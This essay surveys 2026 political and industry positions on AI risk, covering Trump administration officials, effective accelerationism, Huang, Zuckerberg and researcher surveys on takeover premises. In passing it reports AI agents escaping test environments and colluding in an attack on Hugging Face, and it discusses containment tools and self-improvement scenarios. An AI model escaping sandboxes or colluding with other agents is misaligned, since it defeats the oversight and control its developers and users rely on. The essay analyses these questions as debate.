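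On 14 September Trump called the concerns a "hoax" and described efforts to limit AI as part of a "SICK conspiracy", according to Global News' *Trump calls recent concerns about AI risks a “hoax”*. This is a stronger charge than Sacks's charge of panic, because it implies that the people giving the warning know it is false rather than sincerely exaggerating the danger. It is also harder to believe, because some of them run the companies that Trump is counting on to beat China, and they would need a reason to frighten people about their own products. The usual suggestion is that they want rules that would burden their competitors, as Vance argued in Paris.

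The Pentagon has attacked effective altruism. In mid-September, the Department of War (the administration's name for the Defense Department) posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) collects similar remarks from other officials. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of using "sanctimonious rhetoric" to bully the armed forces into giving way. Emil Michael, who oversees research and engineering at the Pentagon, called its ideology "dangerous" and "pretty dystopian".

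EA is a convenient opponent for a Republican administration. Nolan and Forlini cite a 2024 survey in which 70% of its members leaned left, and many members work at the leading AI companies. Nolan and Forlini think officials are using the movement to discredit public anxiety about AI before it leads to legislation. The campaign does not seem to have worked so far. Hostility to AI has grown, and a *Politico* poll found that 63% of Americans saw at least a moderate risk of AI destroying humanity.

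The slogan is about loyalty. Effective altruists try to help people wherever they live, while "Americanism" puts one country first. Whether machines could escape control doesn't depend on either principle. Pinker shares EA's original aims but thinks most takeover scenarios are preposterous, and a nationalist could easily fear that a runaway AI would destroy the nation. Michael's word "dystopian" is closer to an objection to EA's picture of the future, but most of the campaign is about who should have power over American technology.

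Trump made this argument to the UN General Assembly on 22 September, in a 37-minute speech (The Straits Times, *Trump at UN*, 2026). He rejected "globalist" control of AI and said the United States would keep racing to lead it (Datoc, *Trump rejects 'globalist' control of artificial intelligence*, 2026). He also announced that American documents would call AI "super intelligence", and that the government would encourage it rather than rein it in (Stan, *Trump renames AI 'super intelligence' at the UN*, 2026).

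Kratsios spoke at the Security Council a day later. Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti* (2026), a Turkish report, quotes him rejecting any attempt to build a globalist system for controlling superintelligence. He saw no grounds for pausing its development. It also reports that Trump told the General Assembly that the age of AI was gradually becoming an age of superintelligence, and that everyone should be ready for it.

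An AI safety advocate would find these two speeches alarming together, because the approach of superintelligence is the main reason to consider a pause. Whether Trump and Kratsios contradicted themselves depends on what they meant by "superintelligence".

### What the government means by "super intelligence"

Trump made the new name official on 29 September in an executive order, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026). Federal agencies must write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" in their letters, websites, reports and policy documents. Existing laws, regulations and contracts keep the old term.

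Trump wanted the change because he thought "artificial" made the technology sound fake, according to *Trump orders US agencies to call AI 'super intelligence'* (Stanciuc, 2026). He asked his followers on Truth Social to choose between "super intelligence" and "superior intelligence", and 65% of more than 50,000 votes were for "super intelligence". The order mentions no other consultation.

The order uses "super intelligence" to mean whatever federal law already defines as AI. The law firm Wiley's *Executive Order Rebrands AI as “Super Intelligence”* (2026) gives that definition, which covers any machine that works towards "human-defined objectives" by predicting, recommending or deciding something that affects its physical or virtual surroundings. Congress wrote the definition before ChatGPT existed. It sets no minimum level of ability, so almost any program that learns from data qualifies.

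| System | "Super intelligence" under the order | Superintelligence in the usual sense |
|---|---|---|
| A spam filter | Yes | No |
| A program that recommends films | Yes | No |
| AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures | Yes | No |
| A language model that writes proofs and software | Yes | Not yet |
| A machine that far exceeds people across nearly all intellectual work | Yes | Yes |

On this evidence, officials have adopted the word without the premise that superintelligence will arrive. An agency can replace "AI" with "SI" on its website without predicting how capable machines will become. The definition even fits the view that AI is a tool, because it refers to human objectives. That fit should not count for much, though, because the definition was written to describe the software of its day, and an agent that had developed its own goals would still meet it as long as it could also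 pursue goals that people gave it.

Some of the language surrounding the order goes further than the order does. Trump's remark at the UN about one age giving way to another suggests that he thinks the technology itself is changing, and the order's title suggests the same. In a fact sheet, the White House objects to the old name because it implies that the tools merely copy human thinking, Stanciuc reports. The administration thinks more highly of current AI than LeCun, who says that outside mathematics and software it only repeats knowledge people already have, but it worries just as little as he does about losing control of the technology.

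The order gave Kratsios 60 days to propose a new legal definition to Congress. Requiring AI to outperform people at most intellectual work would bring the government much closer to accepting the arrival premise, while keeping the old text under the new name would confirm that Trump had only rebranded the technology.

The White House announced a separate accord with the industry on the same day. Amodei, Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia signed it. *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force* (Stan, 2026) reports that Microsoft and Amazon attended the meeting but declined to sign. The one-page accord contains no penalties or timetable. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance used the occasion to praise the administration's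 preference for working with AI companies over regulating them.

Amodei and Musk had called for a slowdown that month because they thought the most advanced models could become dangerous. Trump called that danger a hoax. Both sides could accept the phrase "super intelligence" because nobody had to agree on what it meant, so the signatures do not show that companies and officials now expect the same thing.

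### A divided administration

Senior officials disagreed about AI oversight. *Inside Trump's new AI playbook* (Curi, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Trump's chief of staff, Susie Wiles, worked privately to encourage some oversight. Sacks and Michael were wary because they feared that a slowdown or new regulation would reduce competition among the leading AI companies.

The oversight that Bessent and Wiles supported is voluntary. *Trump grants exclusive access to new AI before anyone else*, from heise, describes a June 2026 framework under which two security agencies and the Treasury are to draw up a secret benchmark that identifies the most powerful models. The National Security Agency then applies it to new models. Curi reports that by October the Commerce Department had managed reviews of the top models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

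Support for such reviews is compatible with the tool view, because a model that can break into computer networks is dangerous in the hands of a criminal or a foreign government even if it acts only on instructions. In June the State Department official Jacob Helberg made a similar distinction in diplomacy. He was "highly skeptical" of international bodies that govern AI but open to working with allies on specific security threats, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026).

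Bessent has gone a little beyond this. When he met the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng in New York in September, they discussed the use of AI by non-state groups for cyber or biological attacks, and also "rogue" AI agents, which do things their operators did not intend. The United States planned to propose a system for warning China about serious AI incidents, so that both governments could act before a problem spread. Bessent can plan for such incidents without believing that AI could permanently take control, and he may regard them as LeCun does, as the result of careless engineering. But he does think two rival governments should prepare for them, which is hard to reconcile with calling the danger a hoax.

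In public he sounded closer to Sacks. In an interview published on 3 October, he said, "This alarmism without solutions by some of the AI community, that's not leadership." He thought the people at the labs had to accept responsibility for the risks. When the interviewer mentioned that some executives were asking for regulation, he replied, "Well, then they should slow down."

This answer leaves out the reason the executives gave for wanting rules. If one company slows down alone, its competitors pass it and the most dangerous models still get built, so a company may want everybody to slow down but refuse to go first. The labs keep overtaking one another, as Sacks points out, and this makes the problem worse because even a short delay makes a company lose its place. Bessent and Sacks are right that only developers can make a model safe, but each developer may not take enough time to do so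 without a rule that also binds its competitors.

Trump then put both factions into one body. In early October he announced a Super Intelligence Force under four leaders:

- Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and the new "AI czar"
- Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC)
- Emil Michael of the Pentagon
- Scott Kupor, the government's personnel director, who spent years at Marc Andreessen's venture capital firm.

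Carter (2026) reports in *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* that Vance and Bessent are members of the force. The group answers to Trump and Wiles and has no budget or legal authority. Curi reports that it will work for 120 days, or until about the start of February 2027.

Kupor told Curi that there was "no daylight between the president and anyone else" because "we need to win". He argued against legislation, saying the worst mistake would be to assume "a static set of knowledge" and build rules on it that had unintended consequences. This is a reasonable worry about detailed technical rules, which can go out of date within months. But it assumes that AI is changing very fast, and the faster AI changes, the less time anyone has to write rules after something goes wrong. AI safety advocates start from the same belief and conclude that the government should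 act early.

Officials would rather have companies police themselves. Kupor and others argue that outside audits and direct reports to company boards carry serious consequences under securities law, comparable to those of government oversight. The threat of a securities lawsuit may well make executives more careful. But securities law exists to stop companies from misleading investors. A company that plainly told shareholders its next model might escape control would meet that duty, and securities law would give people outside the company no way to stop the model.

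Ferguson has taken a firmer line with OpenAI and Anthropic, two of the companies that signed the accord. He has opened an FTC investigation into both, and into METR, whose researchers helped to study the Hugging Face attack, over AI agents that escaped from their test environments. Here too, an official can hold a company responsible for a faulty sandbox without accepting that the agents had aims of their own.

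In November Amodei proposed a law that would require outside testing of frontier models and let the government block risky training. Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term normally describes a regulator that has come to serve the companies it is supposed to control, but Sacks meant that a leading lab was asking for rules that would protect its position.

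Sacks's charge has some merit, because Anthropic can pay for audits and lawyers that a start-up could not afford. Vance and Kratsios had both warned that safety rules help incumbents. But a power to block the riskiest training would first affect the companies with the most advanced models, including Anthropic. Even if Sacks is right about who would benefit, the danger could still be real, since companies can profit from rules against real dangers, as seat belt makers did.

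### China and the stock market

Nolan and Forlini suggest that the administration attacks fears of AI for reasons that have little to do with the technology: it does not want to fall behind China, and it worries that any slowdown could bring down a stock market propped up by AI shares. If so, officials who call AI a controllable tool may be defending a policy they would follow anyway, and their statements would be weak evidence of what they believe.

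Much of what officials say fits this explanation. Kupor's "we need to win" and Bessent's "We cannot lose our lead to the Chinese" are arguments against slowing down that would apply whether or not AI could take over. Vance also gave a reason to race that would hold even if the danger was real. In May 2025, the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat asked him whether the government could call a pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance, who had read *AI 2027*, answered that he did not know, partly because China might not pause too.

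Fear of a stock market crash explains less. Treasury Secretary Bessent has more reason than most officials to fear one, but he was one of the two who encouraged oversight, while the Pentagon's Michael resisted it. Vance and Kratsios were already dismissing safety concerns in 2025, well before the heads of the leading labs asked for a slowdown. Sacks also has a view of the technology, which he backed with his argument from closely matched models. That view may be convenient for him as an investor, but he could still hold it sincerely.

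A rough calculation with illustrative numbers helps separate rivalry with China from beliefs about AI. An American lead in AI has a value of 1, a Chinese lead 0, and loss of control over AI −10. Let p be the chance that a race ends in loss of control, whichever country is ahead. The calculation assumes that if both countries slow down, the danger disappears and each is equally likely to lead.

| American choice | Value | p = 1% | p = 10% | p = 20% |
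|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep racing | 1 − 11p | 0.89 | −0.10 | −1.20 |
| Slow down alone | −10p | −0.10 | −1.00 | −2.00 |
| Agree with China, which keeps its word | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Agree with China, which cheats half the time | 0.25 − 5p | 0.20 | −0.25 | −0.75 |

Slowing down alone is always worse than racing, because China would run the same risk anyway and would take the lead as well. Rivalry is therefore enough to explain why officials reject a unilateral pause, and their rejection reveals nothing about p. (This assumes that one racer fewer makes the race no safer. If it does, slowing down alone can make sense when the danger is great.)

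Officials' willingness to seek an agreement with China is a better guide to what they believe. If China can be trusted, a deal is better than racing once p is above about 4.5%. That threshold rises to 12.5% if China cheats half the time. Someone who wants to beat China but sees a substantial risk of takeover should at least want to find out whether a deal is possible. Someone who refuses must think the risk is very small, expect China to cheat nearly every time, or have some other objection to dealing with China.

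Trump said in late September that he did not want an AI safety deal with China. He had already called the danger a hoax, and his refusal makes sense if he meant it. Bessent is just as determined to stay ahead of China, but he takes rogue agents seriously enough to discuss them with a Chinese vice premier and to plan a joint warning system. Rivalry with China therefore cannot explain why the two men differ. They more likely disagree about how dangerous AI is.

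## Accelerationists who do expect superintelligence

Guillaume Verdon's case for speed is about physics, while the Trump administration's is mostly about trade and China. According to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*, Verdon announced effective accelerationism (e/acc) in a May 2022 tweet, calling it a product of the "tech Twitter schizosphere". He set out the ideas behind it in his newsletter post *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*.

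### Growth as a law of nature

Verdon starts from the physicist Jeremy England's theory of how life began. Matter in a flow of usable energy, such as sunlight, can rearrange itself into forms that absorb more of it and give it off as waste heat. Verdon concludes that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures ever more energy. Living things do this better than rocks, especially when they reproduce, so he treats evolution as a special case of the same process. Intelligence is a faster version, because an animal that notices patterns can find food without waiting for its descendants to evolve. Companies and states compete for resources similarly, which in his view makes capitalism "a form of intelligence". The aim of e/acc is to speed all this up, in line with what he calls the "will of the universe".

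Torres objects in Truthdig that England's theory is highly speculative, that England does not extend it to economics, and that Verdon infers what people ought to do from what nature does. The last objection is enough to rule out the theory as a guide to conduct, because a tendency in nature does not give people a duty to further it. One reader of the *Notes* imagined a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body should return to the ecosystem. It is also unclear why a process that physics already favours should need a movement to help it.

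Verdon's case against regulation is better. He relies on the statistician Ronald Fisher's theorem that natural selection raises average fitness faster when fitness varies more. Something similar applies to companies. If half of an economy consists of firms that grow by 10% a year and the other half of firms that don't grow, the economy grows by 5% in the first year. The fast firms then make up a larger share of it every year, and after ten years the economy is growing by about 7.2% a year. If a regulator had held every firm to 5%, growth would have stayed at 5%. Verdon argues that rules on new technology suppress this kind of variety, and that no central authority can see enough of a complex economy to know which experiments to stop.

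But selection favours whatever grows fastest, including tumours. If companies run by machines grew faster than companies run by people, they would come to dominate the economy, and nothing in the theorem would protect the people. Verdon does not deny this, and he predicts that higher forms of intelligence will be "naturally statistically favored".

### What Verdon means by near-zero risk

Verdon can be relaxed about such a future because e/acc has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate for intelligence and life". He calls himself a post-humanist. Most usable energy lies beyond the solar system, and he thinks consciousness will have to move into machines to reach it. He adds that humans would not exist if every species among our ancestors had feared branching into something new. That is true, but most of those species are now extinct.

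This affects how to read Verdon's claim that the risk of catastrophe from AGI is zero or close to it. Truthdig quotes him saying that e/acc aims to "minimize existential risk to life itself, as a whole". By that standard, conscious machines replacing humanity and spreading across the galaxy would not be an existential catastrophe. His estimate is therefore not directly comparable with a safety advocate's estimate of the chance that everyone dies, although he also dismisses stories of AI doom as "fictitious", so he probably thinks people are safe too.

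He is equally untroubled that the machines might not be conscious. Bostrom considers it an existential catastrophe if unconscious machines replace people. The *Notes* reply that such "zombie" intelligences would lose out to conscious ones in evolution, but give no evidence that consciousness helps anything compete, and computer viruses spread without it.

Verdon fully accepts only one of the five premises, the cosmic future. He expects minds far beyond today's, but the *Notes* give no date and do not mention language models. The *Notes* attribute accelerating growth to markets and technology together, not to AI that improves AI. He welcomes machine minds that are not extensions of people, and he denies that they would bring disaster. He rejects the idea of a single winner because his argument depends on variety. He likes the idea of an "archipelago of network states", self-governing communities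 that would compete for members and capital.

### Andreessen's toaster

Marc Andreessen used the e/acc label himself, but he described AI very differently, as a tool. In his essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, Andreessen (2023) called it "owned by people and controlled by people, like any other technology". Fortune (2023) quotes his view that AI has no goals because it is not alive, and "is not going to come alive any more than your toaster will". He accepted that AI might be the most powerful technology ever invented.

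Andreessen and Verdon disagree about life as well as machines. For Verdon, life is matter that captures energy and copies itself, and a machine could do both. Andreessen treats life as the source of wants and concludes that a machine cannot have any. But a chess program is not alive, and it works towards checkmate whatever its opponent does. The independence premise requires only that a system keep finding ways to bring about some result, as the agents that attacked Hugging Face did for days. Andreessen's view was easier to believe in 2023, when most people knew AI as a chatbot that waited for questions.

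Andreessen's *Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, from October 2023, is closer to e/acc. It describes an upward spiral of intelligence in which people, companies and machines make one another more capable, and it describes technology's ultimate mission as advancing life on Earth and in the stars. Andreessen thus shares Verdon's cosmic ambitions without expecting a new kind of mind to carry them out.

He is divided on the single-winner premise. In his essay, he wants start-ups and open-source developers to compete freely with the large AI companies, but he names Chinese dominance of AI as the greatest risk.

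### Jensen Huang's AGI

Jensen Huang of Nvidia says AGI already exists. In March 2026, Lex Fridman asked him when an AI would be able to start, grow and run a technology company worth more than a billion dollars. "I think it's now," Huang replied. "I think we've achieved AGI" (Lex Fridman Podcast, *Transcript for Jensen Huang*).

Huang reasoned that Fridman had not said the company must last. An AI agent might write a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents each to use before the company went out of business. Huang put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent", so he was claiming much less than "AGI" usually means. In *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, Kahn (2026) notes that recent research papers had concluded that AGI had not arrived.

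Huang uses "superintelligence" just as loosely, for systems that outperform people at a narrow task, which chess computers have done since the 1990s. At a conference in September he said superintelligence had arrived in some fields, according to a Chinese report by 龙玥 (2026), *黄仁勋发声*. He said he needed a self-driving car only to drive, not to make him an omelette, and he considered it superintelligent at driving because it has a tenth as many accidents as people do.

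Huang treats recursive self-improvement as a set of sensible engineering techniques. A model can practise, reflect on its mistakes and learn from data it has generated. Developers can store what it learns in a small add-on instead of retraining the whole model, then later retrain the main model on the accumulated experience. One method for making such add-ons, low-rank adaptation, can adjust a grid of 16.8 million numbers using about 65,000. Huang accused some people of using the term "recursive self-improvement" as a weapon, to suggest a process out of control. He said a company can do all this internally as long as it tests the product before release.

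Testing before release does not prevent harm during testing, such as the attack on Hugging Face. Huang's list of techniques also does not establish how quickly the improvements would build on one another.

It is harder to say whether Jensen Huang's kind of AGI would lead to a loss of control. *黄仁勋：AI“末日论”太过火* (董静, 2026) reports that he told the *New York Times* podcaster Ezra Klein that AI is software with an objective but no will, and that isolation and other engineering methods can make it safe. He did not say that developers are always in control, and *黄仁勋最新访谈* (冷眸, 2026) reports him saying that a lab that cannot control its own AI must close. He said 80% of Nvidia's engineering goes into checking its products, and he wanted AI companies to move resources from new capabilities to safety checks. He also favoured cooperation with China on AI safety, although he usually sides with Trump on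 AI. *'Don't ship the product'* (Dina, 2026) adds that he supports auditors.

Nvidia sells products for the same problem. *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has emerged as the biggest foil* (Hong, 2026) describes a safety platform that the company launched in September. One part, OpenShell, confines each agent to an isolated environment with limited access to files, networks and passwords. Another, Sentry, runs on separate hardware and can stop an agent within milliseconds if it tries to get out. An Nvidia vice president said the platform could have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. Huang evidently expects agents to exceed their authority, but he regards this as a defect that companies can contain.

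Huang is far more certain than this evidence allows. He told CBS News there was a "0% chance" that the world would end by 2030. *Enough predictions* (Scribner, 2026) reports that when Klein raised Geoffrey Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% chance that AI causes societal collapse, Huang replied that it was "not grounded on science". Hinton largely agrees, having called such figures a "wild guess". But Huang's 0% is also a prediction, and a bolder one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that AI capable of a takeover exists by 2030, a 5% chance that it would try and a 10% chance that it would succeed, for a combined risk of 0.25%. To justify 0%, Huang has to show that one of these steps is impossible.

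Huang sounded more cautious in August, when he said that labs should pace themselves if they felt out of control (Dina, 2026, *Huang said pace yourselves in August. Now he says 0%*). That remark is compatible with his later figure of 0% only if a loss of control could never end in global catastrophe.

Huang does not expect a single winner. The podcast No Priors titled part of its interview with him "The Myth of 'God AI' and Monolithic Models", and he told Klein that open and closed models should coexist. He thinks the United States should worry less about who has the best model and more about whether every industry adopts AI.

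### Meta's balance of power

Mark Zuckerberg uses "superintelligence" in a sense much closer to the safety advocates'. In Meta's August 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he expects people to be using AI "beyond human capacity" within a few years. He wants everyone to have a personal agent that teaches and advises them and invents things on their behalf. He also opposes any policy that would slow American model releases "even by a month", which makes him an accelerationist.

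Zuckerberg's essay takes an intelligence explosion seriously. Once AI can improve itself, he writes, a lab that does not devote substantial computing power to self-improvement will fall behind. A self-improving system might learn to get 100 times as much intelligence from the same amount of power. If it ran on 1% of the world's computing power, it would then slightly outperform everyone else combined, by 1 to 0.99. He writes that such a system is "by definition directing and advancing its own goals", and he accepts that one could come to dominate. He calls this outcome "the singular superintelligence we fear".

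He hopes to prevent this by balancing power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, he argues, that person would have an unfair advantage in court, but if everyone had one, the courts would work better than they do now. He therefore wants billions of people to have agents that check one another, and several labs to build models with different values. He also wants people to direct most of the world's computing power, leaving a smaller share for AI self-improvement.

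Zuckerberg's own example shows how fragile that arrangement could be. If people direct 90% of the computing power and self-improving AI directs the other 10%, but the AI's share becomes 100 times as efficient, the AI ends up with about 92% of the effective computing power. People keep the majority only if their own agents soon get the same improvements. Zuckerberg observes that competitors copy innovations within months, which would be fast enough for a slow intelligence explosion but not for a sudden one.

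He also assumes that agents with different owners will check one another. In the attack on Hugging Face, agents that were supposed to work alone cooperated. This shows that having many agents is not enough, though it does not refute his plan for rival models with different values, because the agents all came from one company.

Platformer says the essay treats AI safety as a question of who has power and neglects whether people can control the systems at all. This criticism is largely fair, although Zuckerberg does discuss control in one section. He argues that once billions of people trust and scrutinise their agents, companies will by definition have solved the problem of making AI serve its users. But people often trust products that work against their interests, and a persuasive agent could win trust it did not deserve.

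Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, is more worried. On 22 November 2026, after the announcement of the Riemann hypothesis proof, he wrote that "superintelligence is arriving" and that models would clearly be "intelligent enough to automate all of AI research". *'Superintelligence is arriving'* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Wang found it hard to imagine people staying in control of AI that improves itself without constraint. *Meta AI chief makes dire warning over impact of superintelligence on humans* (Giella, 2026) reports that he found it equally hard to imagine people controlling AI a thousand times smarter than they are in every field.

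Wang accepts most of what safety advocates believe about AI, yet his company, Meta, expects to spend at least $135 billion this year, largely on AI infrastructure. He says the dangerous path is not inevitable and criticises colleagues who think the only question is how to follow it safely. "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI," he wrote. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse model by months and supported Zuckerberg's call for labs to use most of their computing power to serve customers. Every lab would still continue self-improvement under that proposal, and Wang did not say how much of it would be safe.

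### The same word with different premises

Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, also wants to build superintelligence, but with much less autonomy. His November 2025 essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, proposes systems that would far exceed people in fields such as medicine while staying within set limits and under human control. He treats autonomy as something developers can choose to withhold, whereas Andreessen says machines are incapable of having goals. Withholding it would make a takeover avoidable, provided that the limits work and other companies adopt the same ones.

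Two people who say that superintelligence is coming may therefore disagree about nearly everything that would make it dangerous. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in 2026, warned that AI systems would soon be able to "hack anything" and "acquire real power and resources". Huang uses the word "superintelligence" for a car that can only drive, and Trump's executive order uses it for spam filters. Safety advocates argue that great ability leads to disaster because AI improves itself faster than people can respond, or pursues goals people did not choose. Someone who accepts neither claim can welcome superintelligence as another technical improvement, like faster chips.

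Eliezer Yudkowsky represents the safety advocates in the table. His 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, argues that a superintelligence made with anything like current methods would kill everyone, whoever built it. In Tech Won't Save Us' *How Effective Accelerationism Divides Silicon Valley*, Torres calls him a leading singularitarian and says that hopes for a "vast multigalactic civilization" motivated the rationalist movement Yudkowsky founded. The table's marks for him under explosion and cosmic future rely on Torres, who is a critic.

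LeCun's marks come from his interviews with Fridman and Manyika and his remarks in New Delhi and Seoul. He also told Fridman in 2024 that the concentration of power in proprietary AI was a much bigger danger than any other. Sacks's marks come from his August 2025 post and his CBS interview, and Andreessen's come from his two 2023 essays. "Mixed" means someone accepts part of a premise or accepts it only with a large qualification.

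| | Arrival | Explosion | Independence | Single winner | Cosmic future |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun | Rejects: neither soon nor with LLMs | Rejects: progress is gradual | Rejects: machines have only the drives people build in | Mixed: fears concentrated ownership, not a sudden winner | No statement found |
| Sacks | No statement found | Rejects: no rapid take-off so far | Rejects: calls the fear a panic | Mixed: a danger that competition has prevented so far | No statement found |
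| Andreessen | No statement found | Mixed: a spiral of people, companies and machines | Rejects: AI has no goals | Mixed: wants open competition, fears Chinese dominance | Accepts |
| Huang | Mixed: AGI is here, superintelligence only in narrow fields | Mixed: accepts self-improvement, denies a runaway | Rejects: AI has no will | Rejects: many models will coexist | No statement found |
| Verdon | Mixed: expects higher intelligence, gives no date | Mixed: growth accelerates through markets and technology | Mixed: welcomes machine minds, denies disaster | Rejects: competition should continue | Accepts |
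| Yudkowsky | Accepts: current methods could be enough | Accepts | Accepts | Accepts: the AI itself wins | Accepts |

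## What surveys show about who sees AI as a tool

Most of the people in that table are famous, and several have money or political standing at stake in fast AI development. If almost nobody else shared their view of AI as a tool, we would learn little from it beyond what a few executives and officials think.

Seeing AI as a tool is fairly common among people who work on AI. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), 111 of them rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability that AI causes an existential catastrophe.) Field had invited 1,090 people, most of whom had published at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. About two-thirds of the respondents were academics, a sixth worked in industry and just under a tenth were AI safety researchers.

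The statements came from objections AI researchers raised in 42 earlier interviews about AI risk. Field defined AGI as AI that outperforms the best human scientists at STEM research, a stricter definition than OpenAI's.

### Two sets of beliefs

The last three columns give each group's average rating.

| Statement (shortened) | Agree | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
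| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs, now or in future, may have welfare that matters morally | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing machine learning methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals or drives | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
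| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Drives for self-preservation and control will emerge in advanced AIs | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often slows progress and wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

So 37% accepted the core of the tool view. With 111 people, the sampling error is about nine points either way, but even 28% would mean the view extends well beyond LeCun and a few allies.

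LeCun's doubts about today's methods are even more widely shared, since only 27% agreed that existing methods can produce AGI. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) cites a separate survey of 475 members of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, in which 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI.

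Field's statements cover only two of the five premises, arrival and independence. Field did not ask respondents whether AI would set off an intelligence explosion, whether one lab or country would come to dominate the rest, or whether humanity should spread through space.

Field then linked pairs of beliefs whose correlation was at least 0.25 in strength and unlikely to be due to chance, and found two clusters. (A correlation of 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.) In the "AI as a controllable tool" cluster, people who thought future AIs would be tools also tended to think that the risks were overstated and that a misbehaving AI could always be turned off. In the "AI as an uncontrollable agent" cluster, people who expected AIs to develop drives for self-preservation also tended to think researchers should be concerned about catastrophe.

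These clusters of beliefs don't divide the respondents neatly into two camps. A correlation of 0.25 means that one belief accounts for only about 6% of the variation in the other. Many people also hold beliefs from both clusters. Since 43% called the risks overstated and 77% wanted researchers to be concerned about them, at least 20% must have agreed with both. That is a sensible position, because someone can think the danger is exaggerated and still want competent people working on it.

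### Who wants AGI sooner

Field's most useful finding for a study of accelerationists is that respondents who held the tool beliefs tended to want AGI sooner. Respondents chose between never building it, building it eventually but not soon, building it soon but not as fast as possible, and developing more powerful and general systems as fast as possible. Those who wanted AGI soon rated the statement that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI 3.4 on average, compared with 1.8 among those who wanted it never to be built. Field reports that the link between preferred timing and views on the seriousness of the risk was among the strongest in the data.

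A correlation between seeing AI as a tool and wanting rapid progress doesn't show which view influences the other. People who believe AI can't take over may favor speed because they think delay only postpones the benefits. But the influence could also run the other way, since someone whose career depends on rapid progress has a reason to find the tool view attractive.

Respondents who wanted faster AI development did not necessarily dismiss safety research. Industry respondents gave the claim that future AIs will be tools its highest average rating, yet they were the least inclined to say that safety work wastes time. Their view of safety work is closer to that of Jensen Huang, who wants more engineers checking products, than to that of Sacks or Vance.

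In summer 2024 a team at University College London (UCL) ran a much larger survey of 4,260 AI researchers, which O'Donovan and colleagues also analyse. According to Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025), 29% wanted AI developed as quickly as possible and about four in ten did not. Just over half (51%) thought AGI was inevitable, and 24% disagreed. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely to favour fast development.

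In one survey, supporters of faster AI development therefore tend to be more confident that AI can be controlled, while in the other they tend to be more confident that AGI is coming. These findings fit together if many researchers expect AGI and also expect to control it, as Huang and Zuckerberg roughly do. Neither survey reports how many people hold both beliefs. The UCL question also gave no date, so a researcher who expects AGI in 2150 could have called it inevitable.

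### Unfamiliar or unconvinced

Field suspects that much scepticism about AI risk comes from not knowing the arguments. Instrumental convergence, the idea behind the coffee robot, is basic to the case for worrying about AI takeover. But 63% of respondents had never heard of it or had only heard the name, and 21% knew it well or fairly well.

People who knew such concepts answered differently. Among those familiar with "scalable oversight", meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest. The gap was smaller for the tool statement. Among those familiar with instrumental convergence, 29% agreed with it, compared with 41% of the others. Only about two dozen people were familiar with the concept, so the 12-point difference could easily be chance.

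Alternatively, people may learn these terms because they are already worried. Most of the safety researchers in the sample came from the Cambridge ERA:AI Fellowship, which also funded the survey. The sample probably included only seven safety researchers, because every average that Field reports for them is a whole number of sevenths. If so, their average of 1.29 for the statement that AIs can always be turned off means that none of them agreed with it.

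That is enough for a rough test of the rival explanation. About 26 respondents knew scalable oversight, and about four of them agreed about the off switch. If all seven safety researchers were among the 26, removing them leaves four out of 19, or 21%. That is still only half the rate among people who did not know the term, so the safety researchers do not account for the whole gap. But 19 people is a tiny group, and worried academics may also read more about safety than their colleagues.

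Self-selection can strongly affect survey results. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that people who came to a Harvard event on the subject put the chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment at around 50% before it began. The median AI researcher in a 2023 survey had said 5%. The questions were worded slightly differently and the surveys were more than two years apart, but people who choose to attend an event on AI risk are plainly not a representative sample of the field.

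Field's survey also included a small experiment, the only part that could show cause and effect. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the texts, including one by Stuart Russell summarising the case for worrying about AI, warned about dangerous technology. The fourth was a news article that mentioned neither AGI nor existential risk. Concern rose slightly afterwards, but not by enough to rule out chance.

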